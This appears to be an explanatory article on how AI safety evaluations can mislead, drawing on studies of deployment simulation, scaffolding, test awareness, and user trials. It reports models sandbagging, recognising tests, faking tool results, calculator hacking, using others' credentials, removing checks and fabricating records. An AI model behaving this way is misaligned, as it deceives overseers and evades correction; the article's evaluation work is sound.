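After 10,000 clean responses, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous responses is 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 3,000 in 10 million. The invented company's 2,000 test messages give a limit of about 1 in 667. If its product has a million conversations a week with distressed people, its perfect score is compatible with as many as 1,500 dangerous answers a week. The company would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 responses.

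Many real tests are far smaller than that. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a guide for researchers seeking grants from the company, suggests at least 1,000 items for simple single-message tests and at least 100 for complicated conversations. By the 3/n rule, perfect scores on tests of those sizes would put the failure rate below 0.3% and 3% respectively. These limits apply to the kind of situation tested, which may be much more difficult than ordinary use. Running each of the 100 conversations ten times would give a better estimate of how the model handles those conversations, but the test would still cover only 100 situations.

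Testers can do much better than random sampling if they know which kinds of conversation are likely to go wrong. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is long and involves someone who dislikes their medicine, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of those and in no others. The overall rate is again one in 100,000. Testers who run only such conversations need about 300 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the fault, a thousandth of the number random sampling would require. But if they don't think to test this kind of conversation, they could run a million others and find nothing.

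The 3/n rule assumes that the trials resemble real use, and they seldom do. Specialists write test prompts with particular harms in mind, usually in tidy language and often as a single message. The public writes in slang and in dozens of languages, and may return to the same conversation for weeks. Malicious users don't behave like a random sample either, because they keep changing a request until something works. Deployment simulation comes closer to ordinary use, but it draws on past users' conversations, and future users may behave differently with a more capable model.

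### Single prompts and long conversations

A test of separate messages, even realistic ones, would have missed the chatbot's failure with the man with the tablets, because the chatbot gave in over six weeks. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) sets out how the company thinks such tests should work. It defines a safety evaluation by whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. The definition includes harm to people who make innocent requests, such as asking for the right dose of a drug.

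In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic's warning that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user who wants help with a romance scam claims to be looking for a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals that he intends to prey on vulnerable people.

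Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says, so that the conversation can take a different course each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. That is a stricter standard than averaging over replies, and a suitable one for a product that people use for a long time. If a chatbot gives one dangerous reply in 1,000, and a man receives twenty replies a night for six weeks, he will receive 840 replies. The chance that at least one is dangerous is

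1 − 0.999⁸⁴⁰ ≈ 57%.

This assumes the chatbot is equally reliable every night. If it agrees with people more readily as the weeks go by, the chance is higher, and no test of opening messages will reveal the increase.

Anthropic also objects to measuring safety by counting refusals. A model that refused to discuss suicide at all would score very well, but it would leave a desperate person without sympathy or directions to human help. Anthropic therefore wants testers to measure needless refusals as well as harmful answers. It says a good model will usually help with the legitimate part of a biology or computer security request and withhold the details that would enable an attack.

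A developer can do all this before release, but it requires a convincing simulated user, which is difficult to build. Anthropic's guidance for grant applicants calls simulated users "useful but imperfect" and asks researchers to compare them with real patterns of use where they can. A simulated patient who complains about his tablets for six weeks might stay as fluent and coherent as the language model playing him, and so fail to elicit the replies that a tired man would get.

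Automatic scoring adds another source of error. Companies often use a language model to judge the responses because there are too many for people to read. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that such a judge may pass a harmful answer because it contains a warning. It may also give higher scores to longer answers and to answers from models made by the judge's own developer. A test can therefore come back clean only because the judge missed the failures. Anthropic recommends checking judges against human experts.

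### The same model, measured differently

Bengio and colleagues attribute the evaluation gap, the mismatch between test results and real use, partly to tests that leave out the complexity of real tasks. They also attribute it to models that increasingly distinguish tests from real use or exploit loopholes in the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative beyond a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that this gets harder as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to several systems working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

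Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured some of that variation. Most safety benchmarks send a question straight to a model and score the answer. In a product, the model often works inside a scaffold, which is software that can add reasoning steps, have several copies of the model work on an answer, or divide a task among them. Gringras tested the February 2026 versions of six leading models on four benchmarks, for social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy. The models answered directly and through three kinds of scaffold, producing 60,112 scored responses. Gringras publicly registered the plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis after seeing the data.

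On average, two of the scaffolds each lowered the share of safe responses by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as equivalent. The third, map-reduce, breaks a question into parts, gives them to "worker" copies of the model and combines their answers. It lowered the share by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe response for every 14 questions.

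This happened because many of the questions were multiple choice, and the software usually dropped the answer options when it divided up the task. The workers answered as if the questions were open-ended, and the final step had to turn their answers back into a choice. In a smaller experiment with five models, Gringras used a scaffold that showed every worker the full question. The models scored well on 837 of 1,100 open-ended items with this scaffold and on 843 without it. In multiple choice, the total was 772 both with and without the scaffold.

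The format of the questions mattered more than most of the scaffolds. When Gringras removed the answer options from otherwise identical questions, measured safety rose by 4.8 points on the bias benchmark and by 19.6 points on sycophancy. Scores on a general-knowledge test, included for comparison, fell by 9.2 points. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras therefore treats these as differences in measurement and does not claim that the models became safer. But a developer that publishes one score has still chosen one format, and the reader may not know what score the other would have produced.

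Averages also hid large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. A company that judged a scaffold harmless from the pooled results could be badly wrong about the model it used. Gringras concludes that developers need to test each combination of model and scaffold, and that no single safety score should decide a release. The estimated reliability of such a combined score ranged from 0 to 0.879 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the data don't show whether it would be useless or very good.

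The study's results call for caution, partly because Gringras used Claude Opus 4.6 as the main tool for building the test software and also tested it. He wants an independent team to repeat the work with a different model. The benchmarks cover fairly mild faults, so the results don't show whether tests for help with weapons or for deliberate deception are equally sensitive. Tests can also easily measure the wrong thing, as happened when the questions Gringras first registered as a test of sycophancy turned out not to test it. He kept them as a control under the name "AI factual recall" and added a real sycophancy benchmark.

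This study supports the view that risk depends on context, although Gringras found the effects of the surrounding software, or scaffold, without involving any users. A developer can run the same comparison before release for any scaffold it knows about, but not for those that other companies will later choose.

### When the model recognises the test

A test with the right software and realistic conversations could still mislead if the model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. This matters most when people suspect that a model is hiding misalignment, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend.

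In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in simulated scenarios where the models acted as research assistants inside an AI company. They also examined whether the models could tell the scenarios from real use. They could read the full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, for the three Anthropic models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5. This gave them some chance of noticing if a model suspected it was being tested.

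The UK AI Security Institute reports that it found no misaligned sabotage by any of the three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. It calls this encouraging initial evidence but warns that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when confident of success, which the method might not catch. Running more scenarios of the same kind would reduce the upper limit that the 3/n rule gives for how often the model commits sabotage in them, but it would not remove that doubt, because a model that was waiting for a better opportunity would pass them all.

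Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic found that its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. The company admits that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. It also discusses sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. A model might do this because a human told it to, or by its own choice, for example to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring. Sandbagging would undermine capability evaluations too, because a low score would not show that the model had tried and failed.

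OpenAI says that when a model recognises a test, the result can make its behaviour look either better or worse than it is in real use. Some models often engage in "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about how someone will judge them. OpenAI found that these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. It suggests that what a model thinks a test is for may help to explain the difference. For instance, a model might ignore a warning that it takes for part of a puzzle but obey the same warning on a customer's computer.

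The scores gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour, but developers could still use them to compare models, because models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. That may be enough for a decision like the one about GPT-6.1 Astra, which rested partly on a comparison with the previous model. The scores are less helpful when a developer needs to know whether a failure will happen ten times a year or ten thousand times.

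Developers respond to models' awareness of being tested mainly by making tests more realistic. Anthropic now builds some scenarios from records of real work inside the company and supports them with realistic computer systems. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026), an update to its free tool for automated tests of model behaviour, added 70 scenarios and measures to make scenarios more realistic. But OpenAI notes that more capable models are better at spotting invented data, inconsistent replies from software tools and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction, so a test environment that convinced one generation of models may not convince the next.

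Giving a model live internet access makes a test more realistic than running the model on a sealed computer, but it can also make the test more dangerous, because models have reached outside systems during tests. Ryan reports that Anthropic responded to its own incidents by temporarily stopping many evaluations that give models internet access and monitoring in real time the web-search tests that still need it. Those precautions are sensible, but they give testers fewer chances to see what a model does on the open internet.

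### How far a clean result should reassure anyone

How reassuring a clean result is depends on how often the assessment would catch a model that really was misaligned. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 are misaligned, so that before any testing each has a 10% chance of being one of them. Suppose also that the test never raises a false alarm. If it catches half of the misaligned models, 950 models pass, including 50 misaligned ones. A model that passes then has a

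50 / 950 ≈ 5.3%

chance of being misaligned. If the test catches only a tenth of them, 990 models pass, including 90 misaligned ones, and the chance is

90 / 990 ≈ 9.1%.

In the second case, the test has hardly changed anything. In both cases, the company could say that it tested the model thoroughly and found no misalignment.

False alarms mostly affect how much a positive result proves. If the test catches half of the 100 misaligned models but also wrongly flags 5% of the 900 sound ones, it flags 50 misaligned models and 45 sound ones, so a flagged model has only a 53% chance of being misaligned. The chance that a model that passes is misaligned rises only slightly, from 5.3% to 5.5%. A positive result still changes the odds far more than a clean one does, but it needs further investigation before anyone treats it as proof.

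Suppose a second test also catches half of the misaligned models, and its misses are independent of the first test's. Then 925 models will pass both tests, including 25 of the original 100 misaligned ones, and the chance that a passing model is misaligned falls to 2.7%. But if the same misaligned models recognise both tests and pass them, the second test adds nothing and the figure stays at 5.3%. Even ten realistic-looking evaluations may provide little more evidence than one if they share a flaw.

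Anthropic's *Risk Report* uses this kind of reasoning to conclude that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely in the models it covers. It combines several weaker claims. One is that the company's alignment assessment makes such misalignment unlikely, and the others concern its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes it designed to be adversarial, and the particular way it trained the new models. The report argues separately that safeguards would probably limit the damage if some kinds of misalignment were present. Together, these arguments are a better basis for a decision than a test score alone, provided the different kinds of evidence don't share a weakness. Experience with earlier models may be less vulnerable to evaluation awareness if it includes their behaviour in ordinary work, but a new model may differ from them.

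Using tests to guide training can also weaken a clean result. *nostalgebraist's shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, makes this objection to the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models. The card describes running the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model during training and using the results to decide how to train it further. The writer infers an unstated rule that the company continues until enough tests pass and then releases that version. If so, the released model will have passed enough tests whether or not the underlying problem is gone.

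Luck alone could produce a clean result. Suppose a model keeps a fault throughout training, and each snapshot has a 10% chance of passing the test anyway. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of ten snapshots passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Training could add to the problem by teaching the model to behave well only in the situations that the tests contain. Correcting the faults that tests reveal is still much of the point of testing, but these problems are a reason to keep some tests out of training and give those tests more weight in the decision about release.

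All these calculations depend on how often the assessment catches a bad model, which cannot be determined from the assessment's own results. A developer can estimate this rate by planting known faults in some models and counting how many its testers find, although planted faults may be easier to find than those that arose on their own. It can also compare the test results of models it has already released with how those models behaved after release.

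## Checking pre-release forecasts against behaviour after release

A developer can check how well laboratory testing predicts risk by recording, before release, how often it expects the model to misbehave, then counting how often it does so after release. Accurate forecasts would be strong evidence against the claim that people can detect risk only in use. Inaccurate forecasts would suggest that laboratory testing had missed something, even if the model had passed every test.

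In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked pre-release forecasts for OpenAI's GPT-5 series against the models' behaviour after release. They work at OpenAI, so they could use real ChatGPT conversations for their deployment simulations. Ordinary tests are poorly suited to forecasting, because a model might fail on 10% of prompts designed to provoke failures and still misbehave in only one of 10,000 real replies. A random sample of real conversations roughly matches the mix of easy and difficult requests that people make.

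### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an already released model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
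4. The researchers add any important discoveries to their list, fix the instructions that a grading model will use to recognise each kind of misbehaviour, and count. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same grader on the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

Suppose the invented chatbot company is about to replace its chatbot with a new version, and its records include a conversation in which a woman complained about her pills for a month. The company would leave her messages and the old chatbot's answers unchanged and have the new chatbot write only the next answer. If 30 out of 100,000 answers produced this way, across all kinds of conversation, encouraged people to stop treatment, the company would forecast a rate of 30 per 100,000.

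The OpenAI team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with the "Thinking" version of GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content that ChatGPT should not produce, such as hate, help with violent crime, or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine were mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have completed a task.

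### Which forecasts came before the results

Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind, meaning that the researchers fixed them before seeing the outcomes. They analysed the earlier models retrospectively. They publicly registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The main forecasts were therefore blind but not made entirely before release.

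The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that had previously made models misbehave. These tests cover only nine of the 20 categories. The other method assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common in the new model as in the previous one. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected two errors, one in each comparison, that had both favoured the simulation.

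### How good the forecasts were

The simulation's most favourable result was in predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In the 13 comparable cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction in 12 (92%) and the older tests in 7 (54%). Only four of the 13 cases involve GPT-5.4. Three of the older tests' six misses concern extremist content, where those tests had found no failures in any of the models and so gave no direction. Without these three cases, the simulation was right in nine out of ten and the older tests in seven.

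Nobody can know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so a manager deciding on a release should not assume that a forecast of "more" or "less" has a 92% chance of being right. Across all 27 comparable cases, including small changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 and the older tests in 16. Large changes matter most to a developer, though, and the direction of a small one may be mostly noise.

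The researchers also tried to predict the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the research, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

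That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are common in every model and others are rare. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a logarithmic correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses the previous model's rates.

The formal comparison also failed to show an overall advantage over the previous model's rates. If a forecast gives a behaviour the probability p, and the grader flags K out of N real replies, the forecast's score is

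−[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N.

A lower score means the forecast made the actual count less surprising. The simulation scored better than the previous rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better on average than the older tests, with a p-value of 0.047. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce an advantage at least that large about 5% of the time. Williams and colleagues say this result is not confirmatory, because they corrected the figures after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts of 6 March, the only ones made entirely before release, did not clearly beat either of the simpler methods.

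The rates for five behaviours, taken from Williams and colleagues, show how the gains and losses offset each other. Each rate is the number of flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
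| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

False statements about tools, such as inventing a result that a tool never returned, became three times as common, and the forecast was almost exactly right. A company that relied on the old rate would have underestimated the problem. But the same simulation predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they increased. These two categories nearly cancel out in the average score, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining shortfall.

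OpenAI reports in its summary that the simulation beat both simpler methods in the categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats the figures of 92% and 54%. Neither the summary nor the article mentions that the simulation was no more accurate overall than the previous model's rates. Using those rates as a forecast assumes that nothing changes, so it is bound to do badly in categories selected because they changed. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

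### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1 and is a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its training rewards it. The researchers know of no other significant new form of misalignment in ChatGPT conversations over the period.

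Their automated audit detected the behaviour when they later simulated the release of GPT-5.1 from older conversations, so they conclude that the audit would have found it in advance. This is the study's best evidence that a laboratory can discover a fault nobody was looking for, but it is limited, as they acknowledge, because it comes from one fairly common behaviour. They found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. That search could rule out only behaviours more frequent than about 3 in 100,000, and only if the audit detects everything that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

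The team had already discovered calculator hacking, but they did not accurately predict how common it would be in a later model. They forecast 17 cases per million replies for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 352. The forecast implied that the problem had almost disappeared since GPT-5.2, but it had become three times as common.

To find out why forecasts failed, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 through the simulation again, this time with conversations from its own release. Let F be the original forecast, S the rate in this second simulation, and A the actual rate. Then

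F / A = (F / S) × (S / A).

F/S measures the effect of using old conversations instead of new ones, because everything else stays the same. S/A measures the effect of the simulated environment, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same. The two errors can cancel out, so that if old conversations halve the rate and the simulated environment doubles it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

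The largest errors came mainly from the simulated environment. The researchers estimate that with a perfect environment, their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed it. If so, the largest errors are better evidence of a fault in OpenAI's simulation than of a basic limit on prediction. Testing the fix will require forecasts for later models.

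Changes in what users say mattered less here, but the GPT-5 models were similar to one another and were used in a familiar product. Such changes may matter more when a new model can do much more than the one before it.

The researchers found that misbehaviour rates after release often varied more from week to week for the same model than from one model to the next, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks make the comparison hard to interpret. They counted GPT-5.4's misbehaviour in the second and third weeks after its release, and other weeks might have given somewhat different results. They now think it may be better to base forecasts on only the most recent conversations.

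### What a replay leaves out

A company releasing its first chatbot has no earlier conversations to replay, and outside researchers usually have none either. So Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. With 100,000 of these conversations for each model, forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would behave better in about 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat is therefore useful for a rough outside check, at least of ChatGPT, but not for a precise forecast.

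The main results cover only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and products that other companies build on the models. Someone planning a crime might well prefer a temporary chat, and a hospital's software would probably connect to the model directly. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about either case.

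The method also covers only one reply at a time. Some of the replayed conversations are long, so it can show how a new model responds to someone who has been complaining for weeks, but the old model wrote all the earlier answers. If the new chatbot is slightly more agreeable from the first night, the man with the tablets may be in a very different state of mind by the sixth week, and replaying old conversations will not show that. The researchers report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in preliminary experiments. This is somewhat reassuring about average rates, but not necessarily about the few users who become dependent on a chatbot. The forecast for encouraging emotional reliance, one of the tracked behaviours closest to the man's case, was too low by a factor of three.

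OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it continues to rely on red-teaming and other targeted tests for rare but severe dangers. A replay also measures how a model tends to behave, so it can't replace evaluations of what the model is capable of doing.

A forecast can match the rate measured after release even when the grading is faulty. The same grading model judged the replies before and after release, so if it overlooks a subtle kind of deception, both rates will leave it out. The grader also relied partly on the tested model's written reasoning to detect misalignment, and future models may reveal less in that reasoning. Neither rate measures how many people were injured as a result of bad replies.

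Forecasting is harder for models that act through software tools. A programming assistant may make hundreds of calls to tools that read files, run code or contact a network, and the results depend on the state of the world at that moment. To avoid giving an unreleased model access to live systems, the researchers had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to the network.

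They tested these simulations on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's programming tool. Another model, acting as a judge, was given a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. The simulation fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it. A judge that was only guessing would be fooled 50% of the time. However, the judge was based on GPT-5.4, and a more capable model might notice things it missed. The result also shows only that the simulated sessions looked realistic, not that they can predict how often a coding model will misbehave after release.

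OpenAI ran the study on its own models, using conversations that outsiders cannot see. It registered the forecasts publicly and was open about failures, which makes the results more credible. But independent researchers still cannot repeat the main analysis, and nobody knows whether the method would work as well at another company.

### Why both sides can claim the result

People who favour laboratory testing can point out that the researchers predicted, without looking at any real conversations with GPT-5.4, that lying about tools would triple. People who favour studying real-world use can reply that this forecast relied on hundreds of thousands of real conversations with earlier models, and that observing the previous model and assuming no change worked about as well overall.

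Both are right, because "only in use" can mean two different things. The study counts against the claim that people can detect a system's risks only when they use that particular system, at least for fairly common faults in chat. It is compatible with the claim that people need some experience of real use, whether of that system or another. For a company that releases one model after another, monitoring the current model is already part of assessing the next.

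### Simulated customers at a bank

Simulating users is another way to avoid the problem of old conversations. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, did this at Nubank, a bank that uses AI agents for customer service in Brazil. These agents can take actions as well as talk. One agent answered questions about bank card delivery, and a language model played the customers. Whenever the agent tried to consult the bank's records, the simulator returned made-up data.

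The team checked the simulator against four versions of the agent that customers had already used, using 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations per version. A language model graded every conversation on five criteria, such as whether the agent had failed to replace a card properly. Versions that scored better in simulation generally scored better in real use. This is encouraging, but four versions is a very small sample for a correlation.

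Nubank then used the simulator to choose which changes to try on real customers. Its researchers tested 29 configurations of a newer agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, then compared the chosen model with the existing one in a live experiment. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no statistically significant change in satisfaction. In an earlier live experiment, the newer agent scored 36.69 points higher than the card delivery agent on a satisfaction measure, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not. But the newer agent also handled a wider range of requests, so not all of that difference can be attributed to the simulator.

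Alcobaça and colleagues had an easier task than the OpenAI team, because they only needed to know which version was better. They say a simulator can help with this even if it doesn't reproduce the real rates, because developers can use it to remove the worst candidates before customers use them and leave close decisions to live experiments. Two of the researchers work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator. The study mostly measures good service, so it doesn't show that simulated customers would reveal rare or dangerous behaviour.

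### Combining forecasts with other evidence

OpenAI uses simulation alongside other methods. *How we measure alignment*, which it published on 3 December 2026, describes three approaches: fixed tests, observation of models during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. Deployment simulation is included in the second.

Fixed tests let a developer compare generations of models and check that an old problem has not returned. But they are a poor guide to how often problems occur in real use. OpenAI, for example, found that models respected warnings more often in real use than in tests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points in the six models they compared. The test cases only approximately matched real tasks in Codex, so the exact size of the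 gaps is uncertain.

In an adversarial audit, AI agents with a large computing budget search for failures in another model. Infobae reports that OpenAI's audits caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that stood in their way, and fabricating records without telling the user. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) notes that an audit's findings depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and do not show how often the same failures happen in real use.

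A developer could therefore use an audit to learn what to look for, then a deployment simulation to estimate how common it is, if it is not too rare. Counting again after release would show whether the estimate was accurate. Some failures will still escape the tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. The company paused access and used those failures to build new tests.

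## Trials with human users

A deployment simulation counts bad replies, but it cannot show what people do after reading them. To find that out without releasing a model, researchers can recruit volunteers to do tasks with it. In a randomised controlled trial, they randomly divide the volunteers into groups called arms. One arm uses the model, and the control arm works without it. Because the assignment is random, the arms should be alike in other respects, so a difference in results that is too large to be explained by chance is probably due to the model.

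A trial like this falls between a laboratory test and real-world use. It adds users, who can be impatient or misunderstand things in ways that test prompts don't capture, and it belongs to the human interaction layer in the three-layer framework of Weidinger and colleagues. But the researchers still choose the task, and they keep a comparison group, which people who monitor a released product rarely have. Suppose the invented company learns that 50 out of 1,000 patients who talked to its chatbot stopped taking their tablets. Patients often stop taking tablets anyway, so that number alone doesn't show how much the chatbot contributed. If 30 out of 1,000 similar patients in a comparison group also stopped, the company could attribute about 20 of the 50 cases to the chatbot.

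*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, describes several ways this reasoning can fail. People in the control arm may secretly use a chatbot, or the developer may update the model during the trial. The guidelines also advise researchers to treat a single trial as evidence about one combination of model, task and users, not about AI in general.

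### Medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial of whether language models help members of the public make medical decisions. Experienced doctors wrote and checked the cases. The questions in each case were what was wrong with the patient and what the patient should do, from self-care to going to hospital.

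*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the trial to find out where things went wrong. Working alone with all the facts in one message, the models named the right condition in 95% of cases and the right course of action in 56%. People who talked to a model got 34% and 44% right, no better than people who had no model.

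The models brought no measurable benefit over the control arm, though the comparison doesn't show that they made people's decisions worse. A company that had seen only the 95% result would have greatly overestimated how much its product helped people.

For the first question, Raman and colleagues could follow the loss of accuracy step by step:

| What the researchers measured | Right condition |
|---|---:|
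| A model's answer to one message written by a doctor | 95% |
| A model's answer to one message written by a user | 83% |
| A model's performance over a conversation with a user | 64% |
| The result when the user made the final decision | 34% |

Performance fell at three stages of the exchange. It fell by 12 percentage points when the messages came from users instead of doctors, as users may leave out or misreport details that a doctor would include. It fell by another 19 points when the conversation ran to several turns. The largest drop, 30 points, came between the model's performance and the user's decision, where a user can read the right answer but not recognise or believe it.

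Raman and colleagues call the first two losses failures of "task assumptions". The designers of the original test had assumed that users would write like doctors and put everything in one message. A developer can check such assumptions by collecting some real conversations, and then build a better test. The last loss is a failure of an "outcome assumption", namely that people will do what the model recommends. No set of questions and answers can test that, because it depends on what people do afterwards. By this analysis, better laboratory tests could have revealed about half of the gap, and only a study of people could have revealed the rest.

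The even split is less certain than it looks. The researchers acknowledge that the losses from the first two steps would change if they took the steps in a different order. They calculated the last 30 points by subtraction, so that figure includes the effect of anything else that differed between the simulated and real exchanges. All the figures come from one trial, which they offer as an illustration. They call the 34% "deployment performance", but volunteers in an experiment may behave differently from people at home worried about chest pain.

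Their other examples involve different assumptions. Models that did well in medical licensing exams did up to 15% worse on real patients' records, because hospitals often don't yet have all the relevant facts that an exam question supplies. In another study, health workers preferred notes they had written with a model's help, but the help did not make them better at deciding which patients needed a test. Anyone who measured only the workers' opinions would have called the help a success. The invented company could make the same mistake by asking its users how satisfied they were, since the man with the tablets probably liked being agreed with.

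Many tests also assume that an answer is equally safe for everybody. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models common questions about health and money. Another model then rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, first for an unspecified user and then for a person whose income, health and social life were described. For the most vulnerable people, the rating of the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The gap remained even when the questions included the personal details that people said they would be most likely to mention. Nobody in the study acted on the advice, and the researchers did not formally check the ratings against those of human experts. The study shows that ordinary tests leave out the user's circumstances, but it doesn't measure how much harm results.

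### Novices in a biology laboratory

A model's failure to make its users more competent is disappointing when those users are patients, but reassuring when the worry is that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

Written tests had given plenty of reason to worry. On one test of practical problems in virology, a leading model did better than 94% of the expert virologists who took it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites that earlier result and tests what novices can do with such models. The participants, who had little or no experience of complex experiments, worked on a range of difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, and others could also use several models.

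The models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The published summary describes the novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). It measures the increase in the odds of a right answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. The samples were small, with ten people doing the written tests and 47 others doing the programming tasks, usually one task each.

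In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete a set of tasks that together represent the practical skills needed to produce a virus. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial tested what the models could contribute rather than how well the companies' safeguards worked.

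Only nine people completed the core sequence of three tasks. Four had help from a model (5.2% of that group) and five had only the internet (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

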